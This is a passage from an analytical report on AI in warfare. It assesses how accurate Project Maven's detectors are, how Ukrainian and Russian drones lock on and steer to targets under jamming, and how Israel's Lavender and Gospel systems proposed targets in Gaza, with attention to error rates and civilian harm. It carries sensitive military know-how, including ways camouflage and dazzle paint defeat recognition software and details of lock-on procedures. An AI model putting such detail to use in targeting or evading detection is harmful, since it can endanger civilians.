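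According to Manson, Maven's staff struggled to test their algorithms partly because they had no baseline for human performance. They also objected to comparing software with people, because software can search far more territory and pass what it finds to people for checking. The objection has some merit. If analysts have time for only a tenth of the images, and tanks are spread evenly across them, analysts who recognise 84 per cent of the tanks in the images they look at will find about 8 in every 100. Software with 60 per cent recall, searching all the images, would flag 60. But the analysts would then have to sort those 60 from the false alarms, and no published figure shows how many false alarms there were.

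Reports of Maven's first months conflict even more. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites an accuracy of about 80 per cent for people, vehicles and buildings a week after combat trials began in the Middle East. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, describes special operators in Somalia who found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, but more than half of its detections were wrong. The reports may conflict partly because they cover different places and partly because they use different measures, since "accuracy" can include all the objects that a program correctly leaves unflagged.

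Officials have since said more about Maven's speed than about its mistakes. *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025) reports 20,000 active users and an 80 per cent improvement over a year in the time lag of NGA's models. Whitworth said that nothing in targeting was more vital than distinguishing combatants from non-combatants, but he proposed to judge the year's progress by the models' speed, even though faster models may be no better at making that distinction.

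NGA's page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims "high accuracy" for its detectors. In 2024 the agency began to accredit models by evaluating how developers build and test them (NGA, 2024), and Whitworth announced the first two accreditations in his speech. Accreditation is a useful check, but outsiders can't see how often an accredited model is wrong. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) reports that the wider platform has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no accuracy figure for its detectors. The score of 60 per cent may therefore be well out of date, even though Military Times presents it as current.

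Secrecy makes this hard to settle. Kraus notes that Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years and that its budget is classified. He also suggests that Manson's military sources may sometimes have given her a selective view. Her accounts of failure are probably more reliable than the rest, since officials had little to gain from inventing them.

### Unfamiliar places

A detector works best on images that resemble its training set, and many of Maven's first images came from drones over the Middle East. When the US military used the algorithms in the Philippines, Manson says, accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower, because the objects were different and the background was mostly green.

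Scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent in Ukraine in 2022. The algorithms failed to recognise tanks or pick out objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off, so they were no help in assessing damage after a strike. American officers asked Microsoft, Amazon and other suppliers for better versions. The suppliers retrained the algorithms on new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and the scores then began to recover.

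This kind of failure can be repaired, but only with pictures of the enemy's equipment where the fighting is, and an army may not have those in the first days of a war. NGA tries to prepare by keeping many models for different situations, Whitworth says in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*. It has also tested portable equipment that he says can train a new model in the field within hours or days instead of months.

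More data doesn't always solve the problem. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and developers later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Accuracy is still disappointing, according to Manson, and a drop of sea spray can interrupt tracking on a drone boat with a single camera. She also says that automatic target recognition has not succeeded on the autonomous drones the US is developing, partly because it is difficult to fit the software to many different kinds of drone.

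### Camouflage, decoys and paint

An enemy can also make targets harder to recognise by camouflaging them. Ihor Matviyuk, director of Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds partly autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. His estimate isn't backed by published test data, but he sells such systems and has no obvious reason to understate what they can do. In Euromaidan Press's *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate* (2025), a Ukrainian drone commander describes field tests of target-locking software in which the target had to stand out sharply from its background.

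Matviyuk's estimate concerns recall, but camouflage also lowers precision, as the table shows, because the detector finds fewer launchers while ordinary lorries cause as many false alarms as before. Decoys leave recall unchanged but fill the list with objects that resemble targets. The enemy gains whenever an analyst spends time on a decoy or a missile destroys one.

Some camouflage fools software without hiding anything from people. In 2026, Russian forces began painting trucks with zebra stripes and black-and-white swirls. In UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), the engineer Todd Humphreys explains that a person can still recognise a striped truck, but it no longer resembles the classifier's training images. He expects each pattern to work only briefly, until developers retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles.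 A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and Ukraine keeps adapting. A classifier's test score may therefore be wrong within a week if a new paint scheme appears.

Others are more optimistic. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that recognition software can counter decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, if developers keep supplying new data from the front. One Ukrainian developer told Kyiv Independent that his newer software can keep tracking a vehicle as it passes through shadow or a line of trees, where older trackers, which followed a patch of pixels, lost it. This helps after someone has found the target, so it doesn't address Matviyuk's complaint about the difficulty of finding targets.

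SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from an American think tank, goes further and argues that computer vision is mature and that the remaining problem is slow adoption. The claim concerns two functions, detecting changes from a known baseline and following objects such as vehicles and launchers over time. It is most plausible where satellites photograph the same site repeatedly and an analyst examines what has changed. It is less plausible for a drone searching a treeline for a vehicle under netting. Matviyuk makes a similar distinction: he considers autonomous targeting effective in large offensives, where targets are in the open.

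### A correct label and a lawful target

Even a perfect recognition score would cover only part of the decision to attack. A system may correctly identify a burnt-out tank as a tank, but destroying it again would achieve nothing. A surrendering soldier may look much like one who is about to fire, but the law protects only the one surrendering. A building's legal status depends largely on its use, which may not be visible from above. The school at Minab in Iran, which an American missile hit in February 2026, had once been inside a military compound.

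Scores for different tasks are also not comparable. The 90 per cent accuracy that journalists have reported for Lavender is for judging whether a person belongs to an armed group, not for detecting people or vehicles in camera images.

In his 2025 speech, Whitworth said the president, the defence secretary and the commanders to whom they delegate authority are responsible for positively identifying targets. Those commanders must apply the rule of distinction, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target, is optional under American doctrine. A commander can therefore approve as a target a building that software has located correctly, even if no one has rechecked who uses it now.

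## Ukrainian drones that steer themselves in the last stretch of flight

Terminal guidance is easier for software than searching a landscape for vehicles, because a person has usually already picked the target. Ukraine and Russia have both put terminal guidance software on cheap attack drones, mainly because radio jamming kept cutting pilots off from their drones shortly before impact. By 2026 Ukrainian units were using it widely, and some of their drones could also find targets without a pilot.

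### Why pilots lose their drones near the target

Most small attack drones in this war are first-person-view (FPV) drones. The pilot watches live video from the drone's camera and steers by radio until the drone hits something. A jammer drowns out the pilot's signal by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. A March 2025 CSIS study, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials, soldiers and manufacturers, reports that Russia uses portable jammers to protect valuable equipment within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, and large ones with powerful generators to disrupt much wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with its drones too.

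Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Even when the link works, the picture may reach the pilot two to three seconds late. A truck driving at 40 kilometres per hour covers 22 to 33 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering towards a place the truck has already left.

A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable can withstand jamming without AI, because the pilot can steer it through the cable until impact. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, reports that both armies turned to fibre-optic drones when AI guidance proved difficult. But the cable limits a drone's range, so the armies kept working on guidance software.

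### From lock-on to impact

CSIS describes how pilots use VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems. Before the mission, the pilot enters a PIN. An enemy who captures the drone can't use its targeting function without this PIN. The pilot flies manually towards the target area, watching the video and a signal-quality reading. If jamming starts on the way, the pilot can switch on a "cruise control" that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed zone.

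The pilot finds the target, confirms it by eye and activates the lock, and then the on-board computer takes over the steering. With a module from The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, the pilot flips a switch and a red square appears around the target. One algorithm then follows the target through the video while another works the flight controls, and a neural network keeps refining the target's outline. The drone does all these calculations on board, so it flies on if it loses its link to the pilot.

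As long as the link holds, a VGI-9 pilot can still nudge the drone, for example towards the thinnest armour of a tank. Without the link, the pilot can't correct the aim, move the lock to another vehicle or call off the attack. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour takes 36 seconds to cover the last kilometre, long enough for a soldier to climb out of the targeted vehicle with his hands up or for a family car to pull up beside it. In either case, a pilot without the link can't meet the legal duty to call off the attack.

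Like an artillery shell, a drone that has locked onto a target cannot be recalled. But a shell lands near where the gunners aimed it, while the drone follows its target, even if the target drives from an open road into a village street.

Locking on from further away protects better against jamming, but it lengthens the time the drone flies without the pilot's control. The pilot also has to identify the target when it is only a small shape in a poor picture.

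### What the reported numbers are worth

Most of the published figures come from people with a stake in the technology. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* relays an estimate and a forecast that an unnamed Ukrainian official gave Reuters in 2024. A front-line pilot known as Mex describes his guidance system in the Reuters report *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025). Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes the best-defined test in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* (September 2026).

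| Reported figure | Date | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Piloted drones hit 30–50% of the time; forecast of 80% with AI | Summer 2024 | Official, in GZERO Media |
| Ordinary FPV missions succeed 10–15% of the time, those of highly skilled pilots 30–50% | March 2025 | Front-line operators, in CSIS |
| Success rises from 10–20% to 70–80%, or "three to four times" | March 2025 | Outside analyst, from interviews with soldiers and makers, in CSIS |
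| A guidance module costs $50–100 | March 2025 | Maker (The Fourth Law), in CSIS |
| Lock-on at 1 km on average in combat, up to 2 km in ideal conditions | March 2025 | Outside analyst, in CSIS |
| FPV cameras can't recognise targets at 500 m | May 2025 | Another Ukrainian maker, in ISW |
| The system adjusts to a car from 2–3 km away | November 2025 | Soldier, in Pavlov and Hunder |
| Purchase of 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, out of nearly 2 million drones | 2024 | Outside analyst, in CSIS |
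| Six of seven makers hit a moving vehicle at least twice in three attempts, locking on from 500 m or more | September 2026 | Officials, in Ukraine’s Ministry of Defence |

The CSIS figures are not fully consistent. A rise from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent is a 3.5- to 8-fold improvement, so "three to four times" is right only if the starting rate is near 20 per cent. Highly skilled pilots already hit 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so their improvement is only 1.4- to 2.7-fold, and the module helps beginners most. CSIS also reports that units need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. If every drone has the same chance *p* of hitting, the average number needed is 1/*p*, so eight or nine drones imply a hit rate of about 12 per cent. At 75 per cent the average is 1.3 drones, which makes the improvement more than sixfold. Several interviewees from different organisations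 endorsed the hit rates, but they were giving their impressions, and nobody has published mission counts to support them.

It is also unclear which flights the rates include. If 30 of every 100 drones break down, hit nets or are shot down before their pilots see a target, even perfect terminal guidance could not raise the success rate above 70 per cent. A rate of 70 to 80 per cent is easier to believe if it covers only the drones that came close enough to lock on. The word "hit" is imprecise too. CSIS explains that operators expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", and such a strike may disable a tank without destroying it.

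Others also overstated the numbers when repeating them. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* reports an estimate by Kateryna Bondar, the author of the CSIS study, that Ukraine's military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. The article says this would "easily" increase killing power twelvefold. But if half the fleet becomes three or four times as likely to hit and the other half stays the same, total hits rise by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

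The September 2026 test is better evidence because all seven companies flew the same course. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A company with a true hit rate of 80 per cent would pass about nine times in ten, so six passes out of seven is roughly what one would expect at that rate. But a company with a hit rate of only 50 per cent would still pass half the time. The results are therefore consistent with the high hit rates but do not prove them. The ministry's description of the course also includes no jammers, decoys or other vehicles.

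### From doubtful prototypes to wide use

In June 2025 ISW judged that neither army was yet using AI drones at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw" after almost two years of tests. His quadcopters struggled to get within range of targets and to follow moving ones, although guidance normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones. ISW disagrees with more enthusiastic accounts partly because it uses a strict definition of AI. It classes target locking mainly as machine learning and doesn't consider a drone fully AI-enabled if it relies on a person to tell targets apart.

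Use has grown since then. Pavlov and Hunder report that by November 2025 Ukraine had introduced dozens of such systems, some of them in thousands of drones. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, describes mass production of the Vyriy-10, an FPV drone that carries The Fourth Law's module. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use to 2025 in short-range drones and 2026 in longer-range ones. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Smart weapons* that more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems are in use for strikes and that over 200 companies make AI-enabled drones. It wants computer vision and AI on every drone at the front.

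None of these sources gives the share of strikes that use AI guidance. The ministry says successful AI-guided strikes increased tenfold between January and September 2026, but it gives no starting number, so the increase could be from 100 to 1,000 or from 10,000 to 100,000. The zebra stripes on Russian trucks are some independent evidence that recognition software is not rare, because an army would otherwise have little reason to paint them. ISW's judgement on scale was reasonable in mid-2025 but is now out of date. Its doubts about reliability are harder to dismiss, because people in the industry told Reuters months later that the software often still needed improvement.

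### Strikes far behind the front

Ukraine calls attacks on supply routes well behind the front "middle strike". In The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an Azov Corps officer whose unit helped start the campaign says the unit changed the engines and radios of small fixed-wing drones with a range of about 50 kilometres, such as the American-made Hornet. Some now carry Starlink satellite terminals and can reach 250 kilometres. Commanders divide the roads into sections, assign them to different units and send the drones out "in hunting mode".

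The campaign depends on the layout of Russian supply routes as well as on software. Supplies travel in backpacks and cars near the front, but in tankers and trains deeper in the rear, where there is more road than Russia can protect. The officer contrasts a car carrying about 40 litres of fuel with a tanker carrying several tonnes.

Software also calculates a route from the terrain, gaps in radar coverage and the range of air defences, according to officials cited in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine’s defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026). On the way, the drone can find its position without GPS by comparing the roads and rivers below it with stored satellite images.

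*AI drones behind severing of key Crimea supply routes, says Defense Ministry* (RBC-Ukraine, 2026) reports the ministry's claim that Ukraine's destruction of equipment and supply routes at these distances quadrupled within a few months. Much of that increase may have other causes, since the army also introduced new engines, satellite links and tactics in the same period. The Azov officer also estimates that electronic warfare accounts for only about a tenth of the effort to stop drones. Russia hangs nets over roads and posts men with shotguns every 50 metres along critical stretches, and guidance that survives jamming does little to get a drone past these defences.

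### Interceptors

Ukraine also uses terminal guidance against Russia's Shahed attack drones. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам знаходить і знищує ціль* reports that an operator locks on to the Shahed and the interceptor flies to it by itself, which helps in bad weather, under jamming and when the operator makes a mistake. By late April 2026 the army had received twice as many interceptors as in all of 2025, according to LB.ua's *Міноборони протестувало нове покоління FPV-дронів* (2026). That total does not separate interceptors with AI guidance from those without it.

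Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* says it is highly likely that better use of interceptors explains Ukraine's improved success against these drones, but it doesn't compare guided interceptors with hand-flown ones. The moral stakes of an interception are lower than those of a strike on a road, because the target carries no crew and is on its way to hit something. An interceptor could still hit a friendly drone by mistake, and debris can fall on people below.

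### Russian systems

Russia put target lock-on into service early, on the Lancet-3 attack drone in the second half of 2023, but it worked badly. ISW describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Breaking Defense writes that Russia then apparently abandoned the feature.

Russian developers announced serial production of another drone, the Tyuvik, in May 2025. They say an operator chooses the target and the drone completes the attack by itself, without satellite navigation or contact with the pilot. If so, the Tyuvik divides the work between operator and drone as the Ukrainian modules do.

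### Following a target and choosing one

A drone that follows a target marked by its pilot only has to locate that target in each new image. A drone that chooses its own target must search an area, decide which objects belong to a class such as "truck", and pick one to attack. A poor tracker drifts off the target, as the Lancet did. Choosing a target adds all the detector errors that lower precision, so a drone can fly accurately into the wrong vehicle.

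Some products already fall between the two. Mex says his system has a memory of cars, motorcycles and other objects, and adjusts the point he marks to fit the car. This helps when his aim is slightly off, but if two cars are close together, the software may choose between them. CSIS describes a module from the company ZIR System that detects objects by itself and locks on from a kilometre away. It can recognise infantry, tanks, minivans and civilian cars, among other targets. Soldiers do travel in civilian cars, so the category has a military use, but it doesn't distinguish cars carrying soldiers from cars carrying civilians.

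The clearest evidence of drones that can select their own targets comes from the Azov officer. He says his unit's middle-strike drones can recognise a type of target and attack it without an operator, so the unit can launch several at once. The ministry describes a similar process in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. An operator flies the drone to a designated part of the map, where the on-board system takes over, searches the video and puts a tracking marker on any valid target it recognises.

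Officials also insist that a person always makes the final decision. The two statements are compatible if the drone proposes a target over its satellite link and the operator confirms it. The officer says this is his unit's policy, because it does not want to rely on AI too much. But he also says that the process can run without a person "if necessary", and that a person "usually" decides. The unit therefore requires human approval by choice. Jamming gives it a reason to drop that requirement, since a unit that insists on approval will lose some attacks when the link fails. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian expert describes an operator guiding a drone to the right area, after which it can search for the target alone if it loses contact. He warns that an error on a long flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops.

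His warning would matter less if recognition were very reliable. The ministry says the drones tell decoys from real equipment by comparing shape, surface and engine heat, but it gives no error rate. It reports that related software, which scans drone video for Ukraine's Delta battle-management system, detects 70 per cent of the equipment shown. That figure is the software's recall and does not show what share of its detections are correct.

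Russia may have gone further and built a drone that chooses its own targets. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert observed a group of six Russian drones with coloured wings, apparently so that they could recognise one another. ISW relays reports that this model finds, classifies and selects targets without needing an operator to authorise the strike. The same reports say Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day in test configurations. The drone reportedly carries a good camera and a computer able to process video. This hardware makes the claim plausible, but it doesn't show which decisions were left to the software on a given flight or whether an operator had picked the target beforehand.

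Ukraine's "mother drones" carry two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres. Mykhailo Fedorov, then digital transformation minister, said in May 2025 that they could find and strike targets autonomously. But the claims come from a minister promoting the country's arms industry and a start-up selling the product, so they are weak evidence of how much the drones do alone. The Institute for the Study of War called the real degree of autonomy unclear.

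Together, the sources are good evidence that drones able to select targets are in combat use. They provide much weaker evidence of how often anyone uses that ability, and none documents a particular strike in which a drone chose and killed someone without approval.

### Civilians and the effect of a cheap module

Short-range drones do great harm to civilians near the front. GZERO Media cites a Washington Post report that Russian drones indiscriminately targeted civilians in the city of Kherson. United Nations human rights monitors count civilian casualties from short-range drones separately, but no one can tell from that total what AI guidance contributed, because the same drone may fly with or without a guidance module. A module about the size of a bar of soap may not survive the explosion, and even an intact one wouldn't prove that the pilot had used the target lock. The attacker has the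 pilot's video, which might prove it.

In 2024, confirmed AI-guided models made up less than 1 per cent of the drones Ukraine bought, although Bondar cautions that the real share may have been higher, and Russia's main attempt at AI guidance was failing. Pilots steering by hand therefore probably caused most of the civilian casualties from short-range drones up to then. Better recognition software would not restrain a pilot who hunts a cyclist through a live camera, because he can already see whom he is attacking, and terminal guidance would make him more likely to hit the cyclist.

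The module also lets a commander with few good pilots assign strikes to many more people. Flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice, but soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, according to CSIS. These new operators will have had less time to learn what a target looks like from the air, and they still have to identify targets themselves when the computer steers.

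Guidance can also lower the cost of each hit. If a drone costs $500 and hits 15 per cent of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. Adding a $75 module that raises the rate to 75 per cent lowers that to about $770, so the same budget buys more than four times as many hits. If the pilot has mistaken a civilian for a soldier in 2 of every 100 hits, a thousand hand-flown drones would hit 3 civilians and a thousand guided ones would hit 15, even though the pilots' judgement was no worse. The increase would be smaller if the army stopped after hitting its planned targets and kept the remaining drones.

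Better steering can also reduce harm to bystanders. A drone that loses its link may crash in a field or garden with its explosives, and a unit that needs two drones instead of nine to destroy a gun sends fewer over nearby houses. Whether this outweighs the harm from more successful attacks depends on how carefully the operators choose their targets.

Other forces will be able to make the same trade. Bondar told Breaking Defense that most of the Ukrainian algorithms are based on free, publicly available models, which companies retrained on classified footage from the front. A militia or a small army would struggle to match that footage, and Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to protect this advantage. But ZIR System trained its recognition software on open-source data, and a drone that only follows a target its pilot has marked has less need for software that can recognize a tank.

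## Target generation in Gaza: what insiders and the army say

In the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli army used software on a large scale to propose targets in Gaza for officers to approve. This software works earlier in the kill chain than Ukrainian guidance modules, which take over after a pilot has picked a target. Much of what the public knows about it comes from +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. The magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* relies on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, and its *‘Lavender’* (2024) on six intelligence officers who served in the war. The army disputes much of what these sources said.

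### Buildings, people and the moment someone comes home

The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures to attack. Human Rights Watch (2024) understands that these include military sites, tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures such as high-rises. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the army hits power targets to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas.

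Lavender rates almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. "Where's Daddy?" tracks the phones of people whom officers have marked and sends an alert when one of these people enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm how it works.

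The six officers describe how the army used these tools together against suspected junior militants. Lavender listed people who scored above a set threshold, and an officer briefly checked each name. Software linked the person to a family home, and an officer entered the name into a tracking program such as "Where's Daddy?". When the program signalled that the person was at home, a targeting officer marked the house for bombing. Another program estimated how many civilians were inside. If the estimate was within the current limit, aircraft bombed the house, sometimes hours after the alert. The Gospel also recommended the homes of suspected operatives, so it could separately recommend the same house.

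The army had used related software before. According to Sylvia (2025), it first used Fire Factory, a program for planning airstrikes quickly, in combat during Israel's 2021 operation in Gaza.

### How a person gets a score

The best technical evidence comes from the army's own officers and predates the war. In February 2023 the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence division, gave a lecture about a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or built on the same technology.

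The tool used positive-unlabelled learning. Developers supply data on known militants (the positive examples) and on a large population whose status is unknown. The program looks for characteristics common among the known militants and scores everyone else by their resemblance to those militants. The data include no confirmed civilians, so the program has no reliable examples of civilians to learn from.

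Human Rights Watch argues that this process relies heavily on guesswork. That is a little harsh, because the method can work if the known cases resemble the hidden ones, but here they may not have. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said the army had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. The known militants therefore probably included few junior operatives, the kind of people Lavender had to find.

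Yossi Sariel, who then commanded Unit 8200, described a similar "target machine" in a 2021 book. His examples of suspicious characteristics include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Outsiders can't tell which characteristics Lavender used, but the war made Sariel's examples less informative. Bombing and evacuation orders force ordinary families to move, and people lose their phones or lend them to relatives.

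Some of the training examples may also have been wrong. A source who worked with the data scientists said the examples included civil defence workers and employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. He did not regard these people as militants. A program trained on rescue workers' phone records will give higher scores to other civilians who communicate in similar ways.

A score makes someone a target only once officers set a threshold. According to B., officers attacked people with lower scores on days when they had run out of targets above the usual threshold. When they defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the program's proposed targets began to include police officers and civil defence staff. The law of war presumes that a person is a civilian, as Human Rights Watch notes, so the case for attacking someone should depend on the evidence about that person. If officers lower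 the threshold when targets run short, the case depends partly on how many bombs the air force is ready to drop.

### The officers' claims and the army's answers

The six officers gave their accounts to the journalist Yuval Abraham, who published them without naming the officers. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) draws on the same six testimonies, so it isn't independent confirmation, although the newspaper also spoke to other people about earlier wars. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) responded in a statement to the Guardian and also published the statement on its website.

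| Claim | Who made it | The army's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants | Four of the six officers | Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and it is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack |
| Officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the person was male | B. gave the time; several described the check | Analysts must examine each target independently |
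| Commanders allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant | Two officers, one for each number | Commanders assess each target individually and not by category |
| Aircraft used unguided bombs against junior militants | Three officers | Such bombs are standard, aircraft systems make them precise, and the clear majority of munitions are guided |
| The army preferred to attack suspects at home | Several officers | It "outright rejects" that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes |

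The Guardian's version of the statement, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), opens by calling some of the claims baseless and others the result of a flawed understanding, but doesn't specify which are which.

Several of these answers describe what army directives require, while the officers describe what they did. Both accounts can be accurate if commanders waived or ignored the directives in the first weeks of the war. Records of how long analysts kept each file open would help to resolve this, but the statement gives no figures for review times or accuracy.

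The army said in its statement that it has no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. This is harder to accept, because fourteen months earlier one of its own officers had lectured at Tel Aviv University about a tool that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants. Calling Lavender a database doesn't remove the contradiction, since a database can store scores produced by a machine-learning program. The army may mean that only an analyst's conclusion counts as identifying someone.

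It is no longer disputed that the tools exist. Schrader (2024), in *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets*, reports that the army defended its use of Lavender in April 2024. In June, the IDF (2024) named both Habsora and Lavender as tools it uses. The remaining disagreement is about what Lavender does and how much officers relied on it.

People who used the software are good witnesses to the orders they received, the checks they made and how long the checks took. Some also admitted to things that reflect badly on themselves, including one who said he had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes. Not all of them opposed the software. One defended its use against junior militants despite the errors, and B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

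Six officers' accounts can't show how common a practice was across a whole army. Readers don't know whether the officers worked together or in different units, and colleagues with other experiences may have chosen not to speak. An officer who approved strikes may also have known some figures, such as the result of an accuracy check, only secondhand.

The testimonies also conflict on when the army carried out the mass bombing of junior militants. An officer called E. said it happened only in the first week or two of the war. Other sources said that the army approved the sweeping use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and that everyone on them was added to the tracking programs a few weeks later. Lavender can have played only a small part in the bombings if E. was right, but it may have contributed to many more if the other sources were. By April 2024, according to the sources,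 the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure and partly because most homes were already damaged or destroyed.

### Does 10 per cent error mean 3,700 people?

The officers said that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. If so, it wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on its list. The Lieber Institute, at the US Military Academy at West Point, similarly infers that the system may have misidentified thousands of civilians as members of Hamas.

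The 90 per cent figure comes from a check done before the army gave its approval. Intelligence staff took a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and judged by hand whether each was affiliated with Hamas. The figure therefore estimates Lavender's precision at whatever threshold was in use at the time.

Sampling error alone adds only moderate uncertainty to the estimate. If staff checked 300 names, the true error rate was probably between about 6.6 and 13.4 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names out of 37,000.

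A change of threshold could make a larger difference. B. said that the list held 37,000 names at its peak and that the number changed all the time. Suppose staff drew their sample when the list held 20,000 names, 2,000 of them wrong, and officers then lowered the threshold and added 17,000 people with weaker scores. If 40 per cent of these additions were wrong, the full list would contain 8,800 errors. If staff instead drew the sample when the list was longest, 3,700 errors would be a reasonable estimate for the peak, and shorter lists would probably have had fewer.

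The estimate also depends on who counts as a militant. +972 Magazine describes the sample as a test of affiliation with Hamas, but then treats the 10 per cent who failed it as the only people outside Hamas's military wing. Some people affiliated with Hamas were not in its military wing, because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police and office staff. The army says the law lets it target people who belong to an organised armed group or take a direct part in hostilities. If, for example, the checkers counted 90 of every 100 people in the sample as affiliated, but 15 of those 90 did only civilian work, the error rate would be 25 per cent, or 9,250 names. The checkers may also have counted as errors some real militants whose status they couldn't confirm.

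Estimates of Hamas's size allow a rough check of the 90 per cent figure. According to the Guardian, American and Israeli estimates before the war put the membership of its military wing at 25,000 to 30,000. Even if Lavender had found all 30,000, another 7,000 people, or 19 per cent, would have been on its list of 37,000. Some of them would have been fighters from Islamic Jihad, whom Lavender also marked, but the list could be 90 per cent right only if there were at least 3,300 of these. This is possible if the estimates of Hamas's size were too low or Islamic Jihad was large enough, but the figures give some reason to suspect that precision was below 90 per cent when the list was longest.

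Even a count of the people Lavender wrongly marked would not show how many people the air force wrongly attacked, because being on the list did not by itself lead to a strike and later steps introduced their own errors. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or "just a random man", whom the air force then bombed at home. The sample may have counted such a case as correct, because the phone's original owner was a militant.

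Targets also moved between the alert and the attack. One source described a man who was at home at 8 p.m. but had left with his family by the time the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were inside. According to testimony, the name was right 90 per cent of the time. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tracked phone was still with its owner 90 per cent of the time and that the owner was still at home equally often. If these errors were independent, the intended militant would be in the building in only 73 per cent of strikes.

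The 3,700 figure is therefore a reasonable starting point, but the real number of errors could have been much higher for several reasons. The evidence is enough to conclude that the army expected to mark many people wrongly if it used the list without further checks. One user said the protocol treated mistakes "statistically", so that officers could proceed without knowing whether a particular name was right.

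### What commanders decided

Before the war, the army reserved strikes on people in their homes for senior militants. Officers had to gather evidence of the person's role and find out where he lived and when he was there. People who had worked on targets in earlier wars told the Guardian that a legal adviser signed off on such decisions. After 7 October, according to the six officers, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target for such strikes, whatever his rank. Analysts could not produce enough names by hand, so the army turned to Lavender.

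Commanders also decided how many civilians a strike could kill. B. said the limit for a strike on a junior militant was 15 in the first week, later fell to five and then rose again. Another officer remembered a limit of 20. Two of the sources said the army authorised the deaths of more than 100 civilians in strikes on some senior militant commanders. Peter Gersten, an American general who helped to run the campaign against Islamic State, has said that the limit in that war was typically zero for a low-level commander, and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

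A fixed allowance for civilian deaths is hard to reconcile with the rule of proportionality, which commanders must apply to each attack separately. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told the Guardian that 15 civilian deaths might be proportionate on some occasions, but that an army can't set one tolerable number for a category of targets. Israeli officers could have applied the same allowance without AI.

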